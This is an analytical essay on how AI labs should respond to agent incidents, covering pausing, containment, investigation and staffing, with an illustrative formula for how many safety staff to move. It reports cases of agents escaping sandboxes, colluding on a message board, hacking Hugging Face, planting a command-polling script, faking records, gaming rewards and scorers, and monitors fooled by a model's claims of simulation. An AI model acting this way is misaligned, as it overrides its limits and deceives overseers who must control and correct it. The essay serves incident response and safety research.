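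A similar exercise on 6 July might have exposed the weakness that agents used two days later. But a short trial could easily have missed it, because OpenAI was about to launch tens of thousands of agents and only one had to find a way out. Anthropic therefore recommends long trials for evaluations that will run many times.

OpenAI already knew how to make a restart depend on the model's behaviour, as a milder case from the same summer shows. A model in limited internal use had broken out of its sandbox to post results on the public code-sharing site GitHub, despite an instruction to post them only on Slack. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access, retrained the model and added monitoring. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. That judgement was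 lenient in at least one case, in which the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill and failed only because the command timed out.

### The case for pausing early, and the case against

An early pause limits what agents can do while people investigate, and during training it also limits what the model learns. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors, changed the training tasks and continued, losing three days of training. If it had waited a month, it would have had to discard a month of training or keep a model that behaved this way.

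OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May, and training continued. By late July, the company had locked away the entire research model.

#### Lost research

A broad pause after a serious attack can be very expensive and disruptive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security work, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Stopping ExploitGym for a few days in June would have been far less expensive and disruptive.

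Competition makes long pauses harder to justify. Axios reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, citing the effects of one developer pausing alone while others carried on. O'Brien and colleagues had also warned that careful companies could fall behind. These concerns are a serious objection to stopping development for months, but a weak one to stopping a single evaluation overnight.

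#### Habituation

Frequent needless pauses can lead staff to restart runs without looking, much as alert fatigue does. Anthropic saw a similar problem when human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training tasks as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use longer than they should have been. A lab can reduce this risk by pausing single sessions where possible and requiring a written reason for each restart. It should also adjust monitors that repeatedly stop harmless work. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

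#### Halted safety experiments

A broad pause also interrupts research that could make models safer. Alignment researchers need to run models with tools, and OpenAI's July restrictions applied to anything that could execute code. Locking the weights had a similar effect. According to METR, OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use the main model.

Exempting safety work from pauses would be a mistake, because ExploitGym was itself a safety evaluation. A better option is to prepare a separate environment with no outside connections, where a small group can continue the most important experiments on a suspect model. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work first, but those researchers would have lost less time if such an environment had been ready before the incident.

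### When containment buys time

Good containment makes it less urgent to move staff to the investigation. Suppose an investigation needs 70 person-days of work. Seven people could finish it in ten days, while three would need a little over 23. If the model is still running, those extra 13 days give it more opportunities to do harm. If the lab has stopped the model, locked every copy and saved the evidence, the delay mainly prolongs the pause. The smaller team may then be better, because the other four people can continue their other safety work.

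A narrow pause gives investigators more time than a broad one, provided it covers everything dangerous. If the lab has stopped most of its research to contain one model, each extra day delays that research further, and managers will want a quick answer. Containment can also require a lot of staff, as OpenAI found when it had to rebuild environments and review workloads one by one.

Stopping the model doesn't help much with anything it has already sent outside the lab. If someone copies the weights, the lab can no longer restrict or shut down the copy, which is also why *Deployment corrections* excludes open models. OpenAI's report describes no such copying in July, but OpenAI's agents had obtained and shared credentials for other companies' systems. By 28 July, OpenAI had found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the attack. Stopping an agent does not cancel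 a password, so someone has to contact each owner quickly.

A program can also keep running after the agent that started it has been stopped. During the break-in, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Stopping every agent in OpenAI's own systems would not have removed that script.

Keys and code left behind can help other models too. The Astra relative regained administrator access on 19 July using material that agents had left in the package server about a week earlier. Locking only the model that created this material would not have prevented the second takeover.

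Even harmless information can be impossible to take back once it is public. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results to GitHub, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the competition had already seen the method. Several later record entries credited it.

In all these cases, moving staff to the investigation early makes sense even if every suspect model is turned off. The first to move should be people who can trace credentials, search outside systems and warn the affected companies. Many of them will be security engineers rather than alignment researchers.

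#### No agreed threshold for an emergency

A lab still has to decide when a contained problem has become an emergency. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They recommended that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and practise their escalation procedures regularly.

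OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers when to stop an activity, but not when to call in the rest of the company or a government. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill's triggers for reporting an incident include ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These triggers apply only outside structured testing, so they might not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

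A lab could use a simpler internal threshold and declare an emergency whenever it can't account for every copy of the weights and every credential the agents may have obtained. On 20 July, this threshold would have justified an immediate, company-wide response. On 5 July, OpenAI might have wrongly concluded that everything was under control, since it had cancelled the agents' known credentials and closed the hole they had used. The responders would have had to know what the agents had already learned to apply the threshold properly, and much of that was on the message board.

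## Finding the cause and testing the model

Once a lab has stopped a model, it needs the same few specialists for both the investigation and the model check. These are people who can follow a model's reasoning over thousands of steps, rebuild the conditions it worked in and design experiments around them. Anthropic's work on its own break-ins shows that the two jobs depend on each other.

### What each job needs from the other

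Testers need investigators to tell them which situation to recreate. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour as serious as Claude's attacks on real companies during hacking exercises. Those exercises gave mixed signals about whether they were real and had no solution among the permitted targets. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise like that before the summer of 2026. Once investigators understood what was unusual about the exercises, Anthropic built a similar one and added it to its testing.

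Investigators need to run the model, because a transcript records only what the model did on one occasion. Anthropic's researchers used a method called resampling, in which they restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, sometimes after editing what it could see, and watched what it did next.

Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while maintaining in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. When researchers strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attack. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to continue once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

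An internal research model had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. On 30 July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, though it said it would need more testing to be confident that newer models behaved better. In the resampling experiments, however, the same model usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

Anthropic's diagnosis changed too. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had been told they were offline and kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September it wrote that it should not have used what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

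Anthropic found the first three incidents in two days but took until September to explain them, and even then it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The delay matters because the repair depends on the cause. If the problem was operational, a lab can fix the network and restart, but if the model tends to explain away evidence that it is doing harm, the lab also has to retrain or restrict it.

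Much of the work can still run in parallel:

| Work | When it can start | Who is best placed to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace credentials and affected systems | Immediately | Security engineers |
| Run existing safety tests on related models | Immediately | Evaluation staff |
| Search old runs for similar behaviour | When someone has described the behaviour | Alignment researchers, with AI tools |
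| Recreate the incident and rerun the model | When investigators know the setup | Evaluation staff, alignment researchers and infrastructure engineers |
| Decide which models can run again | When the reruns are finished | People who did not build the model |

The shortage is worst in the middle of this process, when alignment researchers have to interpret old transcripts and design new tests at the same time. Taking them off the transcripts too early is risky, because a test based on a wrong account of the incident may give reassuring results that mean very little.

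#### The people who built the model

Investigators can't do this work well without the researchers who trained the model. METR and Redwood Research spoke with nine of OpenAI's researchers in some depth. One of them told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That could explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, a question an outsider could have spent days on.

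These researchers want the model back in use, and they also chose the tasks and rewards that shaped it. They may find it easier to accept an explanation that blames a broken test than one that blames the training. Even honest researchers could stop looking a little sooner when they find a comfortable answer.

Anthropic has tried adding layers of review. In 2025 its Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the company's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR (2025) received the report and an unredacted draft of that internal review. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major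 incident, which is evidence a lab doesn't have for an unreleased model.

### OpenAI's search through millions of runs

OpenAI had locked away the main model behind the July attack, so it relied on records for much of its investigation. It reviewed the reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of rollouts (a rollout is one attempt by a model at a task) from past training and evaluation. It first improved its methods for detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, then traced how those behaviours had developed.

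Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In at least one of those runs, attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding software also became more common. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a way to write files to where the library was stored, copied the original and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, although the site offered no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

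Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, which seems to explain these cases. OpenAI thinks something similar happened with the message boards. It trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they carried the habit over to improvised channels after they came across notes that other agents had left in shared systems.

The rising trends are better evidence than the individual examples. Hindsight helped OpenAI find more misbehaviour, but it would not by itself make the rate rise if OpenAI applied the same detection methods to early and late training. But other things change during training, including the model's capabilities. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the flawed tasks and see whether it behaved better. That would be very expensive at full scale, and results from a cheaper experiment on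 small models might not apply to larger ones.

Anthropic got a different result when it searched its training records. It found biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, and adding more alignment exercises reduced it. Problems at other labs may therefore not have the same cause as OpenAI's.

#### Were the tasks to blame?

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

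OpenAI might have prevented the attack by removing the bad tasks, but the published figures don't separate the effect of frustration with an impossible task from that of having more time to explore. Agents became more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason, and hard tasks keep agents working longer. A run with the suspect tasks removed and the same time limits would help separate the two, though researchers would need a much better sandbox first.

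OpenAI also can't just delete the 198 tasks, because some may be possible but very hard, and a lab most wants to keep those when it measures the limits of a model's ability. The ExploitGym paper estimates that roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs, or around 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit in the intended way, though models have probably "solved" some of these by another route.

OpenAI and METR also disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the secret codes, or flags, that counted as correct answers. They didn't submit them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. According to METR,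 OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

METR's account is more convincing because it explains why the agents kept going after they had the answers. It also implies that the problem is harder to fix, because hiding the answers better would have done little and a stricter scorer would have given the agents more reason to tamper with it.

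### What a hundredfold drop shows

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation based on ExploitGym. In it, ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the rate of compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI describes preliminary experiments with Codex, its coding product, in which the rate could drop to less than 1% of the baseline. The two passages may describe the same experiments under different names. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, the number of runs or the models it tested.

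If the comparison used the same weights in both settings, the drop shows that instructions and surrounding software have a large effect. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, but gives much weaker support for resuming research tests, which run without some of those protections.

A hundredfold drop can also leave a serious risk when a lab runs enough agents. If 3% of 40,000 agents misbehave in a test, that is 1,200 agents, and a hundredfold drop would still leave 12. The main message board in July started with one agent asking for help.

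Small risks take a lot of testing to rule out. If a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. This calculation assumes that the runs don't affect each other, and that assumption was badly wrong in July. If testers properly isolate each agent, they can measure whether it looks for a way out, but not what it will do after finding a thousand other agents.

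Anthropic's replication had a different weakness. In a simulated version of the exercise that led to the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

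This is not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 had made the same statement during the real attack. Anthropic is rightly cautious about how far the result applies to real systems. The fall from 80% to 30% is good evidence that the newer models are better in this situation, but 30% is far too high to run them in a similar exercise without strong containment.

If a lab lets a model run again under closer watch, it should also test the monitors. Anthropic replayed its incidents through several monitors. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A newer set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because those monitors also accepted the model's insistence that nothing was real.

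### Three outsiders at OpenAI

Three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, began work at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, ten days after the alert that led the company to its own agents. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents collaborated, and whether they concealed what they did. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

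OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the team back twice, so they spent six days on site.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the team could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too unsure of the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How agents communicated, but the set held only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | How the large projects developed, and that agents had faked some of their records |

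OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. METR tried to trace a random sample of the board's messages back to their authors, but succeeded for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler search for agents that had accessed the board, which produced most of the final collection.

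Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the rest. But a keyword search done in good faith can mislead investigators about as badly as one meant to deceive them, so an outside team needs some way to check what it has been given. METR's first draft would have described a minority of the attack, with no way to tell how typical that part was.

The final report, which covers almost only 7 to 13 July, found that roughly 1,200 agents on the board had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the locked research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

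The agents were also more organised than a count of messages suggests. One agent ran much of the cheating research by assigning jobs to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. When an experiment was likely to ruin the task of the agent running it, other agents recruited ones that were nearly out of time. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. A model check that looks at one agent at a time would miss most of this.

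#### What the AI readers could and couldn't do

The team could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average was two million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all. On the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators' AI agents process up to 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to go through a collection of that size in under seven minutes.

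The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators then struggled to make sense of. They lacked time to read much of the output from some of their searches. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the faked records, which the team recognised only the third time it looked at them.

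The humans also made mistakes. Until that visit, they thought a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase, when it was the name of an agent. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors, but acknowledges that nobody could have done a similar investigation in those six days without the agents.

The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had misled them on purpose, though they noticed no case of it. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk. OpenAI would hesitate to send secret transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines. That model would probably be less capable, but it might be good enough for a second opinion.

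### How independent was the investigation?

The investigators posted their report on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Many commenters were grateful for it but unhappy with OpenAI's terms. One complained that the team was much too small and that its scope left out both the earlier activity and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that nobody should call the work independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators again. That commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

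The complaint about scope is more serious. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Anyone deciding whether to let a related model run would want to know these things. Most of the published answers come from OpenAI, and confirming them was outside METR's remit.

The complaint about editorial control is partly right. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. However, METR states that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report discloses, and several of the findings are embarrassing for the company.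 The analysis looks independent, but the choice of questions and the terms of publication were not.

METR is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so its conflict of interest is mainly about access. Its next project depends on an invitation from a lab, so the lab can influence it without making threats.

Labs have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. Every organisation that holds a lab's secrets is another place from which someone can steal them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

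Publishing the details may also help competitors. When METR released a separate study of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that heavy redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he argued explaining the speed-up would show others how to go faster. This is a fair reason to withhold training methods from the public, but not from an investigator trying to find out why a model attacked someone, as long as the investigator can publish the conclusion.

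### METR's proposal, and the 44 incidents behind it

In late July, shortly before its team arrived at OpenAI, METR described what a fuller investigation would involve. It wants AI companies to systematically log serious misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it closely.

The investigators would first establish what the agents did, what safeguards were in place, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder reports that this would require permission to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. METR would also like ablations, experiments in which researchers remove part of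 the training data and see how the behaviour changes. The investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early reports to give the public basic facts.

The case for a regular process rests partly on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping sandboxes or fabricating results. Such behaviour was therefore not confined to one evaluation, but the count doesn't measure how common it is, because nobody knows how many comparable runs went unexamined and a company with better monitoring might well report more incidents.

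The 44 cases also vary widely in seriousness. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its permitted task, and by deceptiveness, meaning what it did to avoid detection. A lab could use the same two measures to decide which cases to investigate, but they leave out actual harm. For example, an agent that openly deletes a hospital's records would score low on deceptiveness despite the harm it caused.

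The OpenAI investigation met only part of METR's proposal. It covered what the agents did but not what caused the behaviour, and the team couldn't run the main model. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to the proposal. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, includes transcripts from outside the incident periods, and lets employees share confidential information. The extra access matters more than the extra time, since eight weeks with the wrong transcripts would have been little better than two days.

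### How far outsiders and AI relieve the shortage

Outside investigators add scarce expertise, but they also take up the time of the lab's own experts. OpenAI's researchers had to answer questions, assemble datasets, repeat METR's check for missing transcripts and review several drafts for errors and secrets. Most of this work fell on people who were still investigating the incident themselves. In early August METR offered to work with a wider set of data, but OpenAI at first chose to continue with what it had already shared, saying that the rest would take substantial extra time to reconstruct.

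The effort can be worthwhile. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident, which its July search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them, a task no lab could have done with people alone. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

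Outsiders are less useful in the first days. METR reached OpenAI after the most urgent containment work was over and published four weeks later. A security company on contract can arrive sooner. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, which assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers and helped validate key findings. But CrowdStrike specializes in tracing intrusions, and OpenAI still needed alignment researchers to explain why its models had carried one out.

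There are also very few suitable outsiders. Assigning three people for eight weeks to each of METR's 44 incidents would take more than 20 person-years. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was also analysing internal data from mid-August to late October for its study of Anthropic's research speed, a project separate from its work on the hacking incidents. A second lab with a serious incident that autumn might have had to wait.

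AI tools almost completely relieve the shortage of people to read transcripts. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is at least ten times as much as the computing for METR's analysis. A large lab can afford that more easily than it can hire another experienced alignment researcher during an incident. But the tools produce more findings for people to check, and the researchers who check them are also needed to design the model tests. If everyone on an investigation runs searches and no one reads the original transcripts behind the results, the investigation will finish sooner but may be wrong about the cause.

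## Whether to move safety staff: the options compared

A lab with twenty safety staff can respond to a warning by sending a few people to investigate while the rest continue their current work, splitting its staff evenly between the investigation and the model check, or putting nearly everyone on the incident. It can also keep a standing response team or bring in people from capability and product work. Usually the best plan is to start with a few people, set a time for a review, and add more only if the warning becomes more credible or more serious. A standing team lets the investigation start sooner, and bringing in staff from outside safety lets the lab add people later with less disruption to other safety work.

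### A formula for how many people to move

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose *x* of the twenty staff investigate. Let *p* be the credibility of the warning and *L* the loss that a full investigation would avert if the warning is true. One unit of cost is the safety work that one person would otherwise do during the investigation, which lasts ten working days. The expected benefit is

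pL(1 − e^(−x/4)).

The part in brackets is the share of the full benefit that *x* people achieve. Four people achieve 63% of it, eight achieve 86% and twelve achieve 95%. Later arrivals add less because the first investigators take the most promising leads.

Moving *x* people costs *x* units, so the net benefit is pL(1 − e^(−x/4)) − x. The lab should keep adding people until the next one adds no more than they cost. The extra benefit from a small increase in staff is (pL/4)e^(−x/4). Setting this equal to 1 gives e^(−x/4) = 4/(pL), and taking logarithms gives

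x = 4 ln(pL/4).

If *pL* is 4 or less, the best number of people to move is zero, because moving even the first person would lose at least as much value as it could be expected to add.

| Credibility | People to move if L = 500 | People to move if containment has cut L to 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (just enough to pause a run) | 4 | 0 |
| 8% (one flag from a monitor) | 9 | 0 |
| 89% (two independent flags) | 19 | 10 |

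Each doubling of *pL* adds about three people, whether credibility or the possible loss doubles. A lab that estimates *L* at twice its true value will move about three people too many, which most labs could tolerate.

The net benefit also changes slowly near the best number of people to move. At 8% credibility and L = 500, moving nine people gives a net benefit of about 27 units, while moving four or nineteen gives 21. At 89% credibility, moving nine would still give 92% of the net benefit of moving nineteen.

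The 4 in the formula is a guess about how quickly extra investigators stop being useful. At 8% credibility, using 2 instead would lower the answer from nine people to six, and using 8 would raise it to thirteen.

### What the formula leaves out

#### Handover time and Brooks's law

The formula doesn't account for how a person's usefulness depends on when they arrive. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, added programmers to a project that was behind schedule and delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he turned this into Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

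*A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) summarises Brooks' three reasons why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, which takes time from the people teaching them. A bigger team also spends more time keeping its members informed. Seven people form 21 pairs who may need to talk, and twelve form 66. Finally, some tasks can't be divided.

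Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and whether it holds depends heavily on timing. Suppose five newcomers join the 70-person-day investigation that seven people would finish in ten days. Each needs two days of briefing, during which they do no useful work and take up half of one colleague's time. If they arrive at the start, the team finishes in about seven days. If they arrive with three days left, the team still finishes in ten. If they arrive with two days left, it finishes almost half a day late.

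*Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) describes a simulation by Hsia and colleagues in which each project likewise had a point before which adding enough people could still let it finish on time. This is hard to apply to an incident because nobody knows when the work will end. Investigators who think they have two days left may discover another affected company and have two weeks left.

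*Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), an analysis of 201 open-source projects on GitHub, suggests that bigger teams produce more in total but less per person. With patterns of collaboration held constant, doubling a team was associated with a 22% to 30% drop in the average member's output, so the doubled team would still produce roughly 40% to 56% more in total. Output was also lower where people spent more of their effort editing other people's code, which resembles taking over a colleague's half-finished analysis.

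These are correlations between team size and output, and the study didn't look specifically at people who joined late. Open-source programmers also work differently from incident responders. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) compared four tools for extracting this kind of data and found that they could give notably different results even for the number of changes to a project's code, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

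Brooks's law applies most strongly to working out why a model misbehaved, because each step depends on the last and a newcomer has to understand all the earlier ones. It applies much less to phoning affected companies or searching logs for a known pattern, which someone can start after an hour's briefing. For working out the cause, the law is a reason to move people early or leave them where they are.

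#### Scarce skills

The formula also treats all twenty people as interchangeable. If only four of them can follow a model's reasoning through thousands of steps, the other investigators will need those four to interpret the results of their record searches and tests. The sample role chart in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework makes an AI engineer responsible for both the technical investigation and taking the model offline. That may work in a small incident, but in a large one it would give two urgent jobs to somebody who is probably also needed for the model check.

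A lab should assign its scarcest specialists first, because an extra security engineer is of little use to a team waiting for an alignment researcher.

#### Minimum cover

A cost of one unit per person is reasonable for people whose work can wait, but far too low for someone watching live models. The twenty-person lab's minimum cover of eleven people comes from work that an incident affects in different ways:

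| Work | During an incident | Minimum cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live monitoring, including alerts about other models | Continue without a gap | 5 people |
| Checks on a model about to be released | Continue, or delay the release | 3 people |
| Safeguards on models the public is using | Fix urgent faults and postpone improvements | 2 people |
| Alignment research | Keep long experiments running and postpone the rest | 1 person |
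| Research papers, new benchmarks, and tests of models with no release date | Wait | Nobody |

Monitoring needs five people. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness and holidays.

This leaves nine people to move, even when the formula gives nineteen. At 89% credibility and L = 500, a tenth investigator would add about 10 units of benefit. Taking that person from live monitoring makes sense only if the resulting gap would do less than 10 units of harm, and a lab that has just had one serious failure can't be confident of that.

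The September escape at OpenAI happened while the company was still carrying out the changes it had promised after July. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), but a person was reviewing the alert within minutes. If OpenAI had moved its monitoring staff to the July investigation without replacing them, the review could have started much later.

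OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives some protection when staff are stretched, because the default is to pause. In principle, an overworked team would stop too many harmless runs rather than let dangerous ones continue, but someone still has to stop the run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. The minimum number of staff it needs for monitoring has probably grown as a result.

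A lab can also reduce the minimum cover it needs. Postponing the release frees the three people testing that model, who have the right skills for the model check. The delay mostly affects the company's revenue rather than safety. Pausing other training runs reduces the number of alerts, but the lab still has to fill the monitoring shifts while anything is running.

#### Learning early whether the warning is true

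The formula treats credibility as fixed, but the first investigators' job is largely to revise it. Suppose two people spend two days looking for a second, independent signal, which uses 0.4 units. If credibility starts at 8% and the second monitor is as good as the first, they have about an 8% chance of finding one. If they do, credibility rises to 89% and the lab moves all nine people it can spare. If they find nothing, credibility falls below 1% and almost nobody else needs to move.

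With L = 500, this plan has an expected net benefit of about 31 units, compared with 27 from moving nine people immediately. It remains the better option unless the two-day delay reduces what the investigation could avert by more than about an eighth. The reduction will often be smaller than that if the lab has already stopped the suspect model, but it could easily be larger if agents are still inside another company's servers.

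The same calculation corrects the zeros in the first table. At 8% credibility and L = 50, the formula gives zero as the number of staff to move, but a two-day check by two people would gain about 2.5 units and lose 0.4. A lab should therefore check a doubtful warning even when a full investigation isn't yet worthwhile.

### Five ways to arrange the staff

#### A small investigating team

A small team achieves a large share of the benefit and causes little disruption if the warning is a false alarm. Its members can also share findings without much formal coordination. METR and Redwood's three investigators learned a great deal in six days, though with much help from AI tools and OpenAI's staff.

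But a small team can adopt the wrong explanation with nobody there to challenge it. That may have happened on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the evaluation run. Small teams also leave questions unanswered. METR found that many agents' runs had ended at the same point early on 12 July but could not explain why. More investigators might have found the reason, although better access to OpenAI's records might have helped more.

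This arrangement suits a warning of low or uncertain credibility, once the lab has stopped the suspect model and saved the evidence. The team should include both security and alignment expertise, even if it has only two or three members.

#### An even split between investigation and model check

If both jobs matter equally, and each extra person adds less than the last at the same rate in both, an even split is the best use of any number of staff. For example, a fifth person on the model check adds more than a sixth on the investigation. Nine people would divide into five and four. An even split also stops managers from putting off the model check until the investigation is over, when pressure to restart may already have built up.

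In practice, the two jobs are rarely equally urgent. If the model check were worth three times as much as the investigation, the same formula would put about seven of the nine on the check and two on the investigation. Timing also matters, because testers don't yet know what situation to recreate in the first days, and half the team could spend its time on standard tests that reveal little about the incident.

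An even split works better in the middle of a response, when investigators can describe the setup and testers can start rebuilding it. It also makes sense earlier if customers are still using one of the models involved, as they were with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In that case the lab can't lock the weights and postpone the check without withdrawing a product.

#### Moving nearly all safety staff

When a serious failure is almost certain and still spreading, most other safety work is worth little by comparison. In the simple formula, at 89% credibility and L = 500, adding even a nineteenth investigator is just about worthwhile. Some emergencies also involve a lot of work that is easy to divide, such as cancelling hundreds of passwords or checking every server an agent may have reached.

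However, going from nine investigators to nineteen raises the expected benefit by only about 11%, while the number of pairs who may need to talk rises from 36 to 171. The lab also has few people left to notice a second incident, and nobody rested to take over when the first group is exhausted.

Moving all safety staff to the investigation can be right for a day or two, particularly if the lab has stopped its other frontier models and so has less to monitor. The move needs a fixed end date, because a long interruption to alignment research could leave the next model less safe.

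#### A standing response team with on-call rotas

A standing team already knows the tools, the people to call and the rules on stopping a run, so it loses little time to handover. This is most valuable when incidents are frequent. OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, and the company expects it may have to pause again, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended dedicated teams modelled on round-the-clock security centres.

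Four full-time responders would take a fifth of the lab's twenty safety staff away from other work, even between incidents. Over a year of 250 working days, the lab would lose 100 units of that work. If having the team ready averted an extra fifth of the loss in a true incident with L = 500, one such incident a year would make up for the lost work. With fewer incidents, the team would need useful work in quiet periods, such as testing monitors or rehearsing shutdowns.

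A rota spreads the burden but needs more people than it may seem to. It takes sixteen people to keep one specialist each from alignment, safety, security and post-training on call, with nobody on duty more than one week in four. Most of them can do their ordinary jobs until an alert arrives, and some would come from outside the safety teams.

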